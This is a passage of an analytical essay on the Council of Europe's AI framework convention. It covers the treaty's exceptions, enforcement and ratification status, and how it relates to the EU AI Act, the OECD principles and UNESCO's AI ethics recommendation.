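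National security did not appear on Strojin's slides about the legal framework. In September 2021 the legal group decided to add a sentence on "possible exceptions to the scope", and the adopted treaty's exceptions are broad. States need not apply it to AI activities that protect their national security interests, provided that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. National defence is outside the treaty altogether, as it is outside the Council of Europe's remit. The national security exception covers an area where CDT Europe and Global Partners Digital had both said AI could do particular harm.

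Enforcement is also modest. CAHAI had asked only for "appropriate follow-up mechanisms", and Global Partners Digital had suggested a committee to evaluate how states carried out the treaty. The treaty creates a Conference of the Parties, in which governments review its implementation. Each state must also report periodically and have effective oversight at home. The treaty has no court of its own. People can complain to the European Court of Human Rights if a state violates the European Convention on Human Rights, but not about a breach of the AI treaty alone.

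Riondel defended the adopted treaty, writing that it works at a high level so that it will remain "future proof", and that it complements existing human rights law without replacing it. Strojin made a similar argument in his slides. This is a fair answer to anyone who expected a technical rulebook, but a weaker one to the complaint about companies, since a treaty can cover them fully without going into technical detail.

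Strojin hinted that the outcome differed from the 2021 design. In his conference abstract, written in March 2024, he recalled that both the treaty and the AI Act had started from horizontal, risk-based, proportionate, future-proof and technology-neutral approaches. The negotiations then brought in "unique elements" relating to technology, commercialisation, and constitutional and political organisation, as well as strategic interests. He thought it worth examining how these influences might affect both laws' "future effectiveness", but he did not say which interests had changed which provisions, or whether he regretted the changes. The clauses on companies and national security are the most likely to have been affected, since commercial and strategic interests bear on them most directly.

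### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI* lists ten signatories from that day, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and the EU. By 23 October 2026 there were 21, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Of the nineteen Council of Europe members outside the EU, all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey had signed. Canada, Japan and Uruguay, which like the United States and Israel are not members, had also signed.

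In late October 2026, more than two years after its adoption, the treaty was not yet in force because only the EU had ratified it. The EU did so on 15 May 2026, at a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needed four more ratifications, three of them from member states.

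## How he saw the treaty fitting with the EU AI Act, the OECD and UNESCO

On 21 April 2021, two months before Strojin spoke at Bled, the European Commission proposed the AI Act. More than half of the Council of Europe's members belonged to the EU and could now expect detailed AI rules that would apply directly in their countries. This raised the awkward question for CAHAI of why they should negotiate a treaty as well.

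The European Commission also wanted the EU to "spearhead the development of new ambitious global norms", as it wrote in *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A footnote to that sentence listed AI work by the OECD, the G20, UNESCO and the UN's telecommunications agency, but none by the Council of Europe.

Kilian Gross, who headed the Commission's AI policy unit, explained the proposal on 20 July 2021, at the conference where Strojin chaired the international panel. In his slides, which the Slovenian Ministry of Justice published, he sorted AI systems by risk. The EU would ban a few uses, such as general social scoring. Providers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, would have to assess them against the Act's requirements before putting them on the market. Chatbots and deepfakes would need a notice or label, and most other systems would face no new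 duties. Providers would have the heaviest obligations, and organisations that use the systems would have lighter ones.

### What Strojin said about the fit

Strojin himself said little on the subject. The text of his Bled and July slides does not mention the AI Act. The July set ends with a picture headed "General missions of intergovernmental organisations", which suggests he saw the organisations as having different jobs. The figure of 830 million people that he gave at Bled is also a simple argument for a treaty alongside an EU law, since roughly 380 million of them lived outside the EU. That argument weakened in 2022, when the Council of Europe expelled Russia, where more than a third of those 380 million lived.

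The rest of the evidence comes from his committee, CAHAI. At the July plenary, it heard from the Commission, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, UNESCO, the UN and the OECD. It then stressed "continued co-ordination and complementarity" with their work, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021). The phrase is the secretariat's summary of the committee's view. Strojin's only recorded contribution on the subject was telling members about the Slovenian conference.

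The diplomatic term "complementarity" does not specify which text should prevail if two conflict. In his 2024 abstract, Strojin treated the Act and the treaty as products of the same human-rights approach, so he probably did not see them as competing.

### A market regulation and a human rights treaty

The AI Act binds companies and public bodies directly. A provider outside Europe must comply if it sells its system in the EU, or if its customers use the system's output there. The treaty binds states and lets them choose how to deal with most companies, so the Act regulates companies much more strongly.

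The treaty's advantage over the AI Act is that it can bind governments outside the EU. If a British welfare office uses AI to decide who receives benefits in Britain, the treaty would govern its decisions once the United Kingdom had ratified it, but the AI Act does not. According to the Council of Europe, countries from anywhere in the world can become eligible to join after the treaty enters into force. The AI Act can become a country's own law only if the country joins the EU or its single market, or copies the Act.

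The two texts also start from different interests. EU legislators based the Act mainly on their power to regulate the single market, so it treats AI largely as a product that should be safe to sell across borders. The Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, but the proposal pursued this mostly through procedures. It required providers to check their data for bias and explain how to use their systems, and left them to judge which remaining risks were acceptable. It did not directly prohibit discrimination, as the international lawyer Thomas Burri pointed out in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*. He also asked whether individuals could sue a provider for breaking the procedural duties.

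The final Act went further by giving people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. The treaty begins with the person affected and calls for remedies, but relies on each state to provide them.

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology who spoke at the July conference, objected to the Act's "hard boundaries" between levels of risk. She would have let companies assess their own risk and seek certification if they thought it was higher than the level the law assigned. The treaty's graduated approach to risk avoids this problem but gives companies less certainty about what they must do.

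The treaty requires more than the Commission's proposal on democracy and the rule of law. The proposal classed certain AI systems for "administration of justice and democratic processes" as high-risk, so the supplier of a court's software would have to use good data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Article 5 of the treaty requires states to adopt or maintain measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, judicial independence or access to justice. States must also seek to protect fair access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely.

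At CAHAI's July plenary, some delegations wanted to concentrate on key elements of democracy, such as human rights, while others also wanted to protect the working of democratic institutions and processes. The treaty covers both. A government that used AI to flood its own country with propaganda might comply with every product rule in the AI Act and still breach Article 5 of the treaty, although the article's words "seek to" would make the breach harder to prove.

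### What the OECD and UNESCO added

The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, before CAHAI existed. Five of them describe trustworthy AI: it should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, work safely, and have people accountable for it. Five more advise governments on matters such as research funding and preparing workers for change. Karine Perset, who headed the OECD's AI unit and sat on Strojin's panel, said 37 member countries and nine partners supported the principles. A month after their adoption, the G20 endorsed principles based on them. Its members include China, which belongs to neither the OECD nor the Council of Europe.

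Perset called the principles a "non-binding yet strong political commitment", but her slides gave more space to practical work. The OECD was building a framework for classifying AI systems by context, data, model and task. The framework had twenty core criteria, and her team was working out how each affected risk. For example, a system would be lower risk if it was a small pilot project and higher risk if people could not opt out of it. No system performing a critical function would count as low-risk.

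Strojin showed the framework's web page at Bled two days before its 30 June deadline. The framework was relevant to CAHAI, which was designing its own method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe, members at the July plenary noted the need for "synergies" with the OECD on the inherent features of AI systems. Perset's list of risks to human rights, in turn, built on the Council of Europe's work.

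The OECD's most lasting contribution was probably its definition of an AI system. The version Perset showed describes a machine-based system that produces "recommendations, predictions or decisions" for a given set of objectives. The Commission's 2021 proposal used similar wording, and Article 2 of the treaty closely follows the OECD's 2023 revision. Using a definition that many governments already accepted reduced argument and made it easier for companies to follow several sets of rules.

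UNESCO had a wider membership, which included most of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In November 2021 its 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a soft-law text that covers education, culture and the environment as well as human rights. Burri found the draft highly abstract but thought that worldwide texts like it might spread AI norms across the global south and "shave off some of the Western edges".

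The organisations' joint project was globalpolicy.ai, a website that Strojin also showed at Bled. Perset described it as a neutral portal for eight intergovernmental organisations. Work began in February 2020. The partners soft-launched the site at the Council of Europe in June 2021 and planned a full launch for September at an EU event in Slovenia. Each organisation ran its own page, with links to its main projects and a feed of AI news. The partners hoped the site would help officials and the public see what each organisation was doing, and lead the organisations to start joint projects.

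A treaty would not provide any of this, and the portal was cheap and quick to set up. But the portal can't resolve conflicts between two sets of rules. It is good evidence that the organisations were talking to one another, but much weaker evidence that their rules would fit together.

### The argument that a treaty would come too late

Burri thought the important rules on AI were already forming outside treaties. Traditionally, states agree on a treaty and then put it into national law. With AI, engineers' associations, researchers and companies wrote ethical principles first, and legislators then turned them into binding law without waiting for a treaty. He called this "norm diffusion".

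He cited the European Commission's proposal as evidence, matching its article on data to earlier principles about avoiding bias, its article on transparency to principles about explaining decisions, and its article on accuracy and robustness to principles about safety and misuse. International bodies had been slower, and by the time the OECD adopted its principles, the Commission was already preparing the policy paper that led to the AI Act.

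He was pessimistic about the treaty that CAHAI was considering. He thought national and EU legislators would have "locked in" their laws before governments could finish negotiating, which would make a substantial treaty hard to achieve. A treaty could only repeat a consensus reached elsewhere, and states would feel less pressure to comply with it.

The argument challenges Strojin's complaint about soft law. If principles with no legal force can become binding EU law within a few years, they have achieved much of what he wanted from a treaty. Burri knew this process firsthand, having co-written the law section of one of the engineers' documents he traced.

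Similar wording doesn't prove, however, that the Commission took a rule from the ethics documents, because both could have drawn on older law about discrimination or product safety. Burri conceded that the proposal's procedural duties, including its central requirement to manage risk, could not easily be traced to ethical principles. He thought the Act had inherited some of the principles' softness, which supports Strojin's doubts about them. He also allowed that international law could make the norms more durable.

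Another worry was that EU countries would have two sets of rules for the same AI systems. Companies and judges might not know which to follow, unless the treaty was so close to the Act that it added nothing. The best reply is that the treaty was also meant for countries outside the EU. Even if it changes little in France, it could be the first general AI law to bind the governments of Georgia or Canada, provided they ratify it.

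### What happened when the EU joined

The EU had a lot of influence in the negotiations. Its member states were 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members, and in November 2022 their governments authorised the Commission to negotiate for the EU. The Commission was also trying to get the AI Act passed at the time, so it had good reason to oppose any treaty wording that would force changes to the Act.

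The treaty is much looser about companies than the Act, so it does not look as if the EU simply dictated it. It also came earlier than Burri expected, since the Committee of Ministers adopted it four weeks before the EU adopted the Act. He was more accurate about its content, which is general enough for the EU to join without rewriting its own law.

When the EU signed the treaty in September 2024, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, described it as "in line with our Artificial Intelligence Act", Eunews reported. On 3 June 2025, the Commission asked for authority to complete the process. Its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) described the Act as "setting a standard globally". The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The member governments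 gave final approval on 21 April, and the EU ratified the treaty in May.

The terms of that approval support the worry about duplication. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) states that the EU will implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law, and acknowledges that the treaty and the Act "coincide to a large extent". People in the EU therefore gain few new protections from the treaty.

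Because of this overlap, the EU has sole power to join on behalf of its 27 countries, which do not ratify the treaty themselves. This makes it harder for the treaty to enter into force, because the three member-state ratifications it needs must currently come from the nineteen members outside the EU.

The EU also wants 27 votes in the treaty's review body, the Conference of the Parties. If every current signatory ratified, the EU would hold a majority, with 27 of 47 votes. The other parties can block this because the parties must adopt the rules of procedure by consensus. If the EU fails to get these votes, the Council of the European Union wants the Commission to propose letting member countries join alongside the EU. The fear of EU dominance is well founded on this point, although it concerns the treaty's future supervision more than its text.

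The reply that the treaty reaches beyond the EU has proved only partly right. Wahl reported in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that, a year after the treaty opened for signature, the EU and sixteen countries had signed it, including five countries from outside the Council of Europe. Only four more had signed by October 2026, and none had ratified.

The AI Act proved less "locked in" than Burri had assumed. On 29 June 2026, six weeks after the EU ratified the treaty, its member governments gave final approval to amendments to the Act, according to the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls them the Act's first formal amendments.

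The amendments postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first relevant standard only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated. The amendments also added prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

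The delay supports part of the case for a treaty, because it shows how quickly legislators can change even a binding regional law, and a commitment to other countries is harder to revise. But the treaty sets no deadline for rules on high-risk AI, so it would probably not have prevented the delay even if it had been in force. If it enters into force before December 2027, the EU will have a duty to other countries to address the risks of companies' AI before many of the rules it chose for that purpose apply. Until those rules apply, the EU would have to rely on the parts of the Act already in force and on older laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.
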